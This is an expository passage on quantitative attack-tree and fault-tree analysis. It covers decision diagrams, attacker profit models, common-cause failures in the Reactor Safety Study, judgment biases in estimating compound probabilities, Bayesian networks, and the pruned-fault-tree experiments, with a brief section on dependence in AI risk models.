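The algorithm may overstate the lowest cost of an attack but never understates it, and overstating is the dangerous error for a defender. The same would hold for an estimate of how much study a task requires. One skill often serves several purposes, so a tree of knowledge is likely to have many shared steps, and counting a shared step each time it appears makes the task look harder than it is.

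With probabilities the error can go either way. Take

$$(a \land b) \lor (a \land c)$$

and give every step a probability of 0.5. Each branch has a probability of 0.25, and the OR rule combines them as $0.25 + 0.25 - 0.0625 = 0.4375$. That rule assumes that the branches are independent, but both of them fail whenever $a$ fails. The goal requires $a$ together with at least one of $b$ and $c$, so the right answer is $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. For the earlier tree, $(a \lor b) \land (a \lor c)$, the same probabilities give $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$ when the right answer is 0.625. An analyst therefore cannot treat the result as a safe upper or lower limit. (Distinct steps can also succeed or fail together because of a common cause, which is a separate problem.)

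Required skill survives. With skill levels of 3, 2 and 2, the tree $(a \lor b) \land (a \lor c)$ gives $\max(2, 2) = 2$, which is correct, because $b$ and $c$ together reach the goal and neither needs more than 2. Counting a step twice makes no difference when the rules are "smallest" and "largest". Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up algorithm is right on any tree without ordered steps if two conditions hold:

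- Combining a value with itself under either rule leaves it unchanged.
- Unnecessary steps cannot affect the answer.

Shortest time with the steps done at once also qualifies.

The bottom-up method fails for cost because it keeps only one number for each branch. In Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's office example, a forged badge works at both the turnstile and the door. The bottom-up method records $30 for passing the turnstile and $80 for the door. Their alternative records four figures: $0 for neither, $30 for the turnstile alone, $80 for the door alone and $100 for both. The cost at the AND node is the last figure, which cannot be calculated from the $30 and the $80. The drawback is that the number of figures doubles with every extra branch the analyst has to track.

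### Binary decision diagrams

The usual remedy is to stop calculating on the tree itself. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that asks about one basic step at a time, in a fixed order, until the answers settle whether the goal is reached. It never asks about the same step twice on one path, so it cannot count a shared step twice. For $(a \lor b) \land (a \lor c)$, the diagram is:

- Is $a$ complete?
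  - Yes: the goal is reached.
  - No: is $b$ complete?
    - No: the goal is not reached.
    - Yes: is $c$ complete?
      - Yes: the goal is reached.
      - No: the goal is not reached.

To find the lowest cost, give "reached" a value of 0 and "not reached" a value of infinity, and work backwards. At each question, the attacker either skips the step or pays for it:

$$v = \min(v_{\text{no}},\ v_{\text{yes}} + \text{cost of the step})$$

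With the costs of 3, 2 and 2, the value of the question about $c$ is $\min(\infty, 0 + 2) = 2$. The value for $b$ is then $\min(\infty, 2 + 2) = 4$, and the value for $a$ is $\min(4, 0 + 3) = 3$, which is the right answer.

If the length of a path is the total cost of its "yes" answers, the shortest path through the diagram is the cheapest attack. Standard methods for finding the next-shortest paths therefore give the next-cheapest attacks. In this example, the second-cheapest attack is $b$ and $c$ together, which costs 4, so a defender who makes $a$ impossible raises the attacker's cost by only 1.

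For total probability, the rule at each question becomes a weighted average:

$$v = (1 - p)\, v_{\text{no}} + p\, v_{\text{yes}}$$

"Reached" has a value of 1 and "not reached" a value of 0. In the diagram for $(a \land b) \lor (a \land c)$, the branches lead to $b$ and $c$ only if $a$ is complete. The values are 0.5 at $c$, $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$ at $b$, and 0.375 at $a$.

*Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) describes the equivalent method of adding the probabilities of the successful paths. In this example, the path through $a$ and $b$ has a probability of 0.25, and the path through $a$ and $c$ without $b$ has a probability of 0.125, for a total of 0.375. The paths also give the probability that the goal and a particular step both occur. For $b$ this is 0.25, so if the goal is reached, the probability that $b$ was completed is $0.25 / 0.375$, or two in three.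 Multiplying along a path still assumes that the steps are independent. If they are not, the analyst needs their joint probabilities.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues credit Rauzy with a similar algorithm from 1993 for calculating failure probabilities in fault trees. Their own contribution is to make the method work for a wide class of attribute domains.

### How hard the calculation gets

Asking the questions in a good order can keep the diagram small, but in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the number of basic steps. Finding the best order is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a method that is always fast. In practice, rules of thumb often find a good order.

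The difficulty lies partly in the problem itself, not only in the diagrams. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful set of steps in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, even if the tree has only AND and OR nodes. Turning a logic puzzle into a tree shows why. Suppose the puzzle has $n$ statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions, such as "the first is true or the third is false". The tree has two basic steps for each statement, one for "true" and one for "false". An AND node at the top requires at least one step from each pair and at least one step that satisfies each condition. Every successful set then has at least $n$ steps, and a set of exactly $n$ exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to find the smallest set would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

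Many real trees are easier to solve than this, because their shared steps are close together. If a node is the only link between the steps below it and the rest of the tree, an analyst can solve that part separately and replace it with a single basic step. Only the parts that contain shared steps need a decision diagram.

Steps that must happen in order need a third rule, for SAND nodes. For the shortest time, the rules are "smallest" at OR nodes, "largest" at AND nodes and "sum" at SAND nodes. In the pickpocket tree from the previous section, suppose that having fast fingers takes 3 units of time, walking next to the victim 15 and the traffic accident 1. The skilled attack takes $\max(3, 15) = 15$ and the lucky one $15 + 1 = 16$, so the shortest time is 15. That gives four cases:

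| | No shared steps | Shared steps |
|---|---|---|
| Order does not matter | Bottom-up, fast | Decision diagrams, slow in the worst case |
| Order matters | Bottom-up with a third rule, fast | No efficient general method |

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues leave the last case as an open problem. Ordinary decision diagrams ignore order, and a diagram that tracked it would have to cover a very large number of possible orders. Methods exist for particular quantities, such as integer programming for the shortest time. Timed automata can handle several quantities but require a lot of computation. In 2021, *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* also listed as open the problems of finding the several best attacks and finding the best trade-offs between quantities in trees with ordered steps but no shared ones. The 2022 paper solved both. The general problem still appears to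 be open, and Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's 2025 framework excludes ordered steps for simplicity.

A tree of prerequisites may mostly escape this case, because it needs few SAND nodes.

### Attackers who want a profit

The cheapest attack may be unlikely to work, and the one most likely to work may cost more than it brings in. Schneier first deals with this by setting a cost limit. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the analyst ignores every attack that costs more than that. This assumes that the attacker is after money and that any attack within the limit will succeed.

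A fuller model subtracts cost from expected gain. If a set of steps $A$ succeeds with probability $p(A)$ and costs $c(A)$, and the goal is worth $G$, then the expected profit is

$$p(A)\,G - c(A)$$

and the attacker chooses the set with the highest profit, or stays at home if none is positive. Suppose a $20,000 bribe works with probability 0.4 and $60,000 worth of threats with probability 0.9:

| Contents of the safe | Profit from the bribe | Profit from threats | Attacker's choice |
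|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | −$4,000 | −$24,000 | Neither |
| $70,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 | Bribe |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | Threats |

An analyst cannot find the best choice by keeping only the most profitable option at each node, because the right choice at a lower node depends on what the attacker still has to do higher up. Suppose the contents are worth $100,000. Threats are more profitable than the bribe if the burglar has nothing further to do. If the burglar also has to get away, which works with probability 0.7, the profits fall to $8,000 for the bribe and $3,000 for threats.

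One solution is to keep every option that no other option beats on both cost and probability, a set economists call a Pareto front. The bribe and the threats would both stay, while a $70,000 plan with a probability of 0.8 would go, because the threats are cheaper and more likely to work. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show how to treat a whole front as the value of a node, so that their algorithms can carry it up the tree. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* builds a different kind of front, which pairs each set of defences with the attacker's best response to it. The owner of a safe could use it to see how much more trouble each extra dollar of security causes a burglar, although it does not model the burglar's gain.

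Two early papers on combining cost with probability are *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-parameter Attack Trees* (2006) and *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-parameter Attack Trees* (2008). According to Kordy and colleagues, both also consider the attacker's penalty. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that the algorithms in these papers take exponential time regardless of the tree's shape. Willemson and Jürgenson later calculated the attacker's expected outcome with the basic steps taken in order. Order can change the profit, because an attacker who tries the least certain step first can stop if it fails and save the cost of the rest.

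The profit formula assumes that attackers know the costs and probabilities, can put a price on the goal, and do not mind risk as long as the average profit is good. It also includes the cost of every step, even if the first one fails. These assumptions might suit a professional burglar, but they suit Schneier's example of terrorists willing to die for their goal much less well, and someone learning out of curiosity hardly at all.

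### Missing values

All these methods need a value for every basic step. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) argues that breaking an attack into smaller steps often makes the values harder to find, although analysts often assume it makes them easier to find. A bank may know how often criminals copy its customers' cards but not how often they use a particular technique, so its data apply to a node in the middle of the tree.

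If the analyst knows a range for each step, the simplest method is to calculate twice, once with all the low values and once with all the high ones. If a bribe costs between $10,000 and $50,000 and threats cost between $40,000 and $80,000, the cheaper of the two costs between $10,000 and $50,000. The method works for the quantities in the first table because raising the value of a step never lowers the result. It assumes the true values lie within the ranges, and it does not show which part of the final range is more likely.

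An estimate can also be expressed as a fuzzy number, in which each possible value fits to some degree between 0 and 1. For "about $20,000", a value of $20,000 might fit completely and $30,000 only partly. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) reports that the decision-diagram method for shared steps no longer works with fuzzy values, which need a different method.

Buldas and colleagues instead treat the tree as a set of equations and let the analyst enter whatever is known, at any node. Suppose a commuter can take the bus or cycle, the quickest journey takes 25 minutes, and the bus takes 35. The tree requires that

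$$\text{quickest} = \min(\text{bus}, \text{bicycle})$$

so cycling must take 25 minutes, even though nobody measured it. The analyst can also enter comparisons, such as that one kind of attack is more frequent than another, which a tree has no way to express.

The data may contradict each other, as when one source puts the quickest journey at 25 minutes and another puts the bicycle journey at 15. Buldas and colleagues always keep the equations that come from the tree, but relax the data in one of two ways. The first adds the pieces of data one at a time and drops any that conflict with those already accepted. The result can depend on the order, because whichever of the two journey times is added first excludes the other. An early mistake could therefore exclude good data.

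The second way treats the data as limits and moves them as little as possible to make them consistent. If one source puts the quickest journey at 25 minutes or more and the other puts cycling at 15 or less, the method moves both limits to 20, a figure neither source gave. Both ways assume that the tree is right and the data are wrong, although a contradiction could equally mean that the tree is missing something.

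When there are too few data to determine every value, many solutions fit and the software returns one of them. Buldas and colleagues consider any consistent set of values better than none, because it lets the analyst start asking "what if" questions. That is reasonable for comparing two cash machine designs, but it is a weaker basis for a decision about a person, because a value the software filled in to satisfy the equations looks the same on the tree as a measured one.

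## Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the probabilities of required steps is correct only if the steps are independent, meaning that the success of one does not change the probability of any other. Suppose a task has ten required steps, each with a probability of 0.5. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing all ten is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. If they all succeed or fail together, perhaps because they depend on the same recipe, the probability is 0.5. Each step has the same probability in both cases, so an analyst who studies the steps one at a time cannot tell which case applies.

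The separate probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ do set limits on the answer:

$$\max(0,\ p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)) \le P(\text{all}) \le \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

$$\max(p_1, \dots, p_n) \le P(\text{any}) \le \min(1,\ p_1 + \dots + p_n)$$

These limits are often too wide to be useful:

| | If independent | If they stand or fall together | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ten steps at 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
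| All of ten steps at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 |
| Any of ten steps at 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 |

When steps tend to succeed or fail together, someone is more likely to complete all of them, and less likely to complete at least one, than if the steps were independent. The zeros apply to steps that interfere with each other, such as two dishes that need the only oven at the same time. Decision diagrams can handle shared steps, but not distinct steps that tend to succeed or fail together.

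That tendency often comes from something the tree leaves out. Suppose half the people who attempt a ten-step cake are practised bakers, who complete each step with probability 0.9, and the other half are beginners, who complete each with probability 0.1. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of person is baking gives every step a probability of 0.5. But the probability of completing all ten is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.1^{10} \approx 0.17$$

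which is almost 180 times the figure for independent steps.

### The Reactor Safety Study

US nuclear regulators ran into this problem in the 1960s. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. The contractor's estimate was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first such accident. The AEC never published the estimate, and attributed the error to common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several components. For example, two pumps might fail because the same crew had maintained both incorrectly.

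In 1972 the commission tried again on a much larger scale. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of more than 50 people that produced the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. Rasmussen planned to combine the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The team wanted to estimate the probability that a reactor's core would melt, which had never happened in a commercial reactor.

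They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows the possible consequences forward. Fault trees work backward from each failure in the event tree and supply its probability. For a burst pipe, an event tree might ask whether the plant still has electric power, and then whether the emergency cooling starts. The order matters because cooling pumps without power are certain to fail. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, that the power is off on one such occasion in 100, and that the pumps fail by themselves one time in 100. The yearly probability of a burst pipe with no cooling is then

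$$0.001 \times (0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.01) \approx 0.00002$$

The analyst can account for that dependence by considering the pumps separately for each state of the power supply, but can't draw a branch for a cause they haven't thought of, such as a maintenance error.

Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, presented early results to Congress in 1974 and compared the chance of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind in poker twice. Critics objected that the odds in poker are known and the odds for reactors were very uncertain. The comparison also makes the reactor look safer by treating its failures as independent, like poker hands dealt after a shuffle, when they can share a cause.

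### Three control rods

For common causes they had not drawn, Rasmussen's team used a method they called the square-root bounding model. They calculated one probability that was meant to be too low and another that was meant to be too high, multiplied them and took the square root. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, picked out one use of it. The event was the failure of three adjacent control rods, which help to shut a reactor down. A single rod fails with probability $10^{-4}$. If the rods are independent, all three fail with probability $10^{-12}$, which was the lower bound. For the upper bound, the team assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail on 1% of occasions, which gives $10^{-6}$. The estimate was therefore

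$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". They thought the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the bounds is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, 500 times the square-root estimate. Taking the square root gives the assumption of independence, which nobody believed, as much weight as the alternative.

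They preferred an estimate from experience. In one test, the whole emergency shutdown system of a US-designed reactor in Germany had turned out not to work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years, and with monthly tests a fault would last about two weeks before anyone found it. The probability that the system is out of action at a given moment is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{659} \times \frac{2}{52} \approx 6 \times 10^{-5}$$

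or four to five times the Study's own estimate for that system. A single failure is thin evidence, but it does at least include whatever common causes were at work. Where there was no such experience, the reviewers wanted analysts to give bounds instead of a single number, and to carry the uncertainty through to the end.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already shown that a common cause could disable a variety of safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Someone at the plant started the fire by mistake, and the systems failed together partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart. Seven of the eleven relief valves failed early on, and the other four failed after five and a half hours, when the compressed air supply they shared ran out. Rasmussen's team treated the time to that last failure as random, with an average of five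 and a half hours, and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 on the next.

They also noticed that the Study covered only event trees that looked reasonably likely to lead to a melted core under normal analysis. A common cause might make one of the discarded sequences likely, so correcting the remaining sequences would not be enough. They advised working on the causes themselves, such as fires, earthquakes, floods and human error, since there are fewer causes than ways for them to combine.

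### What the reviewers accepted

The seven-member review group, which included earlier critics and defenders of the Study, judged the method more favorably than the numbers. It called fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more, although one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that these methods could show with much confidence that a core meltdown was very unlikely. The reviewers also accepted expert guesses about individual steps. They compared them to the final odds in horse racing, which agree remarkably well with the results over the long run because the people who set them have watched many races. They thought more caution was needed with guesses about events nobody had experienced, such as a burst reactor pressure vessel.

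The reviewers could not say whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. Poor treatment of common causes had probably lowered it, but the estimate had been raised by ignoring operators' ability to improvise, which had saved Browns Ferry. The reviewers were sure only that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five either way, was too small. The study team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to another 98.

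In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Study's executive summary and warned against uncritical use of its absolute figures. The industry disagreed with the reviewers about how far off the figures might be. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), argues that the Study was probably too pessimistic, and that if it was too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Bartel reports that in 2015 Robert Budnitz, one of the reviewers who had criticized the Study, judged its frequencies "more or less right". Even if his judgment is a reason for confidence in the frequencies, nobody had that reason in 1975.

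### Counting common causes

Later analysts gave common causes a place of their own in the fault tree. In the simplest version, a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables its twin as well. Suppose each of two pumps fails with probability 0.01, and 5% of those failures are shared. The probability that both fail is

$$0.05 \times 0.01 + (0.95 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0006$$

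instead of the 0.0001 that independence would give. Almost all of the total comes from the first term, so making the pumps individually more reliable helps much less than it seems to, unless it also removes the shared cause.

The effect is large in real plants. The NRC recalculated the frequency of core damage for five US plants with every common-cause term set to zero. The estimates fell by about a third on average, ranging from 12% at Peach Bottom to 59% at LaSalle. These percentages are shares of a calculated risk, and they leave out any common cause the analysts did not model.

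For larger groups, analysts use alpha factors. In a group of $m$ similar components, $\alpha_k$ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly $k$ of them fail:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of such events. The NRC built a database of events from US plants to supply the counts. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, examined an attempt to calculate separate factors for each type of cause. For a pair of components, the general figure for both failing is about 0.02. For extreme environmental stress it is 0.22, about ten times higher. The reviewers argue that such failures do not belong among random ones at all, because something like debris in the cooling water causes them, and an analyst can model the debris directly.

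Dividing the data by cause also leaves very little in each category. About a quarter of the entries have an error factor above 20, meaning the top of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle estimate. One in twenty has an error factor above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would discard every entry above 20. The causes are also uncertain. The database allows one cause per event, but in one example a pump fails because a steam leak makes the room humid and someone had not sealed a cabinet after maintenance, which lets the humidity reach the pump.

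Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu report that analysts studying earthquakes have long treated component failures as either fully independent or fully dependent, which can hide or exaggerate important risks. Nuclear engineers find partial dependence difficult even with decades of failure records, so we shouldn't expect to infer it from a tree of what a person knows.

### Judging "all of these" and "any of these"

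An analyst without records might simply ask people how likely it is that all the steps will succeed. Psychologists have found that people are bad at this even when the steps really are independent. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, offered people a choice of bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw:

| Bet | Probability of winning |
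|---|---|
| Draw one red marble from a bag that is half red | 0.50 |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 0.48 |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 0.52 |

Most people preferred the bet on seven reds in a row to the bet on a single draw, and the single draw to the bet on at least one red in seven tries, so both times they chose the worse bet. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) explained this by anchoring, in which people start from the probability of red on each draw, 90% or 10%, and do not move far enough away from it. People therefore overestimate the chance that all of several events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. Tversky and Kahneman applied this to a nuclear reactor, which has so many essential parts that it may well fail even if each part is very reliable.

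People can judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This kind of error was less common when questions asked for counts instead of percentages. Asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100 were in each group. People collecting estimates for a tree could therefore ask about 100 attempts instead of asking for a percentage.

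### Estimates with many stages

Splitting a goal into steps and combining the estimates arithmetically can produce the opposite error, although these experiments seem to favour it. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, in *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. His win does not prove that the estimate was wrong, because events with a 2% chance do happen, but the method would have made almost any candidate look very unlikely to win.

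Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He gives three reasons why such estimates come out too low. When people estimate the probability of a stage, they don't sufficiently revise their picture of the world to reflect the success of the earlier stages. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1, so an analyst could make anything look unlikely by adding stages, even ones that aren't real obstacles. And they overlook ways of reaching the goal that skip a stage.

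Bar-Hillel's gamblers and Silver made different mistakes. The gamblers knew the probability of each draw and combined the draws badly. Silver combined the stages correctly, but 50% was the wrong figure for a later stage. The remedy is to judge each stage given that the earlier ones have succeeded:

$$P(A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) = P(A_1)\, P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_n \mid A_1 \land \dots \land A_{n-1})$$

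where $P(A_2 \mid A_1)$ means the probability of the second stage given the first. This formula is always true and assumes nothing about independence. For the ten-step cake, the first step has a probability of 0.5. Someone who has completed it is probably a practised baker, so the second has a probability of 0.82, the third 0.89, and each of the rest about 0.9. The product is 0.17, the right answer.

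So decomposition does not in itself bias an estimate downwards, and it can make estimating easier. Rasmussen's experts never had to guess the probability of a melted core, only the probabilities of individual events that many of them had dealt with. But the formula requires an expert judging the eighth step to imagine someone who has already managed seven difficult things, which may be hard for an expert who thinks the whole task is impossible. The formula also covers only a single route, so the probability of reaching the goal by any route may be higher.

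### Capabilities that rise together

Models of the risks from AI also usually multiply the probabilities of several steps. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify these risks tend to overlook dependence between events. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, based on an expert workshop, that most current models assume their parameters are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. They point out that an AI system's capabilities tend to rise together, so a system that is useful for one step of a task is probably useful for the others. They give no measurement of this tendency's strength. The tendency is plausible for steps that consist of finding things out or writing something, but less so for steps that need materials or manual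 skill.

Assuming independence also affects estimates of uplift. Suppose an AI system raises the probability of each of ten required steps from 0.5 to 0.6. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing all ten rises from 0.001 to 0.006, a sixfold increase. If they succeed or fail together, it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, an increase of a fifth. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore greatly overestimate both the difficulty of the task and the AI system's relative contribution.

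Measuring the dependence is a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters. With $n$ parameters there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairwise correlations, so five parameters have ten and ten parameters have 45. Jackson and colleagues take this as a strong practical argument for using few parameters.

Even a complete list of pairwise correlations may not be enough to calculate the probability that every step succeeds. Suppose two steps are independent, each with probability 0.5, and a third succeeds exactly when the first two both succeed or both fail. Every pair of steps is then independent, and an analyst who checked only the pairs would expect all three to succeed with probability 0.125. The correct probability is 0.25, because the third step always succeeds when the first two do.

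### Bayesian networks

The main remedy is a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain quantities that states how the probability of each depends on others. An arrow runs from one node to another if the second depends directly on the first, which is then called its parent. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

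$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Take two steps in making a loaf, kneading the dough and shaping it, and add a node for whether the person is a practised baker. Arrows run from that node to both steps:

| Practised baker? | Probability | Kneads well | Shapes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The probability of doing both steps well is

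$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.41$$

whereas multiplying the two separate probabilities gives 0.25. The network also lets the analyst reason from one step to the other. If the person kneads well, the probability that they are a practised baker rises from 0.5 to $0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9$. The probability that they will shape the loaf well then rises from 0.5 to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. In an ordinary tree, marking one basic step as complete leaves the probabilities of all the other basic steps as they were.

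The analyst can keep the tree and still gain this. An AND or OR node can become a node in the network, with a table that contains only zeros and ones. The basic steps stay below it. The analyst then adds arrows from one basic step to another, or from a common cause, such as a power cut, a storm or a general level of skill, to every step it affects.

The first drawback is the size of the probability tables. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. A good choice of structure can avoid this. For example, ten baking steps that depend only on whether the baker is practised need just 21 numbers, one for the baker and two for each step. But this works only if the steps are independent once the analyst knows whether the baker is practised. A hot kitchen that spoils the dough at several stages would violate that assumption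 and need its own node. Large networks can also be slow to calculate.

Someone also has to estimate the probabilities in the tables. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated figures where there is little historical data, and that modelling a dependence can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat its purpose. For example, an expert who knows roughly how often beginners knead badly may have no idea how often they do so in a hot kitchen with old yeast. Some workshop participants doubted that the available data justified more complicated models, which can give a false sense of accuracy.

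The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop. Someone who bakes a good loaf may bake more often and so get better at baking, but the network cannot have both an arrow from success to practice and one from practice to success. Analysts usually get around this by copying the network for each week, so that an arrow can run from success in the first week to practice in the second. Each copy adds nodes and arrows, and the analyst must also estimate how much a week of practice helps.

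## Missing branches and adversaries who adapt

Better probability estimates can't make up for steps missing from a tree, and if an analyst leaves out a way of reaching the goal, nothing else in the diagram looks wrong. Leaving an alternative out of an OR node makes the task look harder than it is, as when a tree for making bread omits sourdough. If the tree instead omits the oven, a requirement is missing from an AND node and the task looks easier than it is. The total probability of the routes in a tree is therefore a lower bound only if the analyst has got those routes right.

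Analysts usually start with the goal and keep splitting it into subgoals, so the tree contains only what they thought of. Buldas and colleagues consider starting instead from every weakness in the system, but they expect this to be impractical in complex settings because the weaknesses combine in so many ways. Thirty weaknesses form more than a billion possible sets. This approach would also miss any weakness that nobody has discovered yet.

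Another precaution is to add a branch for "all other causes" and give it a probability. Someone then has to judge how much is missing from the diagram, and psychologists have tested how well people do this.

### The car that will not start

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known test in 1978. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), they showed one group of college students a fault tree for a car that will not start, with six named causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. Two other groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the named causes. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably did not cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused, counting only failures that delayed a trip by at least a minute.

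| Average answer out of 100 | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29 people) | Second pruned tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
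| "All other" if people had allowed for the removed causes | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The last row adds the removed causes to the 7.8 that the first group gave to "all other". With the first pruned tree, "all other" should have risen by 39 points but rose by only about 6. With the second, it should have risen by about 53 points but rose by only 15. Most of the removed causes' share went to the causes still in the diagram, so the share of failures attributed to batteries rose from a quarter to more than two fifths.

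A second study produced the same result. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. Leaving out branches can therefore lower people's estimates for the top of a tree even when they are free to allow for other causes.

Fischhoff and his colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree gave 6.0 to "all other", and the 16 who saw the first pruned tree gave it 21.5, when the right figure would have been 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still failed to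 account for more than half of the missing share.

The experiment tests whether the groups' answers are consistent. It can't show whether they are accurate, because nobody measured what actually stops cars from starting. The removed branches were also large and familiar. An analyst who has studied a system for months is unlikely to forget a part as obvious as the battery, and more likely to miss something obscure. Obscure causes may matter less, but they are harder to notice. The experiment asked for counts out of 100, which reduces some errors in judging combined events, but the error still occurred.

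### Why people overlook what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability: people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and the diagram brings only some causes to mind. The second is ambiguity, since someone might count a loose battery cable under "battery" or "all other". The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, which would be a reasonable inference. To separate these explanations, they varied how credible the cover story was and separately observed people coming up with causes themselves.

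The remedy depends on the explanation. If the problem is availability, analysts could ask people to list causes before showing them the tree. If it is credibility, analysts would do better to say plainly how little work went into the tree.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by pruning, but still did not fully allow for what was missing. The mechanics' results fit this finding better than they fit the verdict that mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students. Fischhoff and Merz, in *The Inconvenient Public*, add that people rarely ask what someone has left out, even when they could. A patient could ask whether a doctor has mentioned every side effect, but doing so takes unusual confidence.

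Real failures show the kinds of things experts miss. Slovic and colleagues report that the designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Before the Teton Dam collapsed in 1976, its engineers were certain that they had solved the serious problems that arose during construction. Analysts typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams, although about one in 300 failed when the reservoir was first filled. An analyst can check a tree against a failure rate like this, because the rate includes failures from causes left out of the tree. If the tree for a typical new dam gives a probability of one in 100,000, it is probably missing branches.

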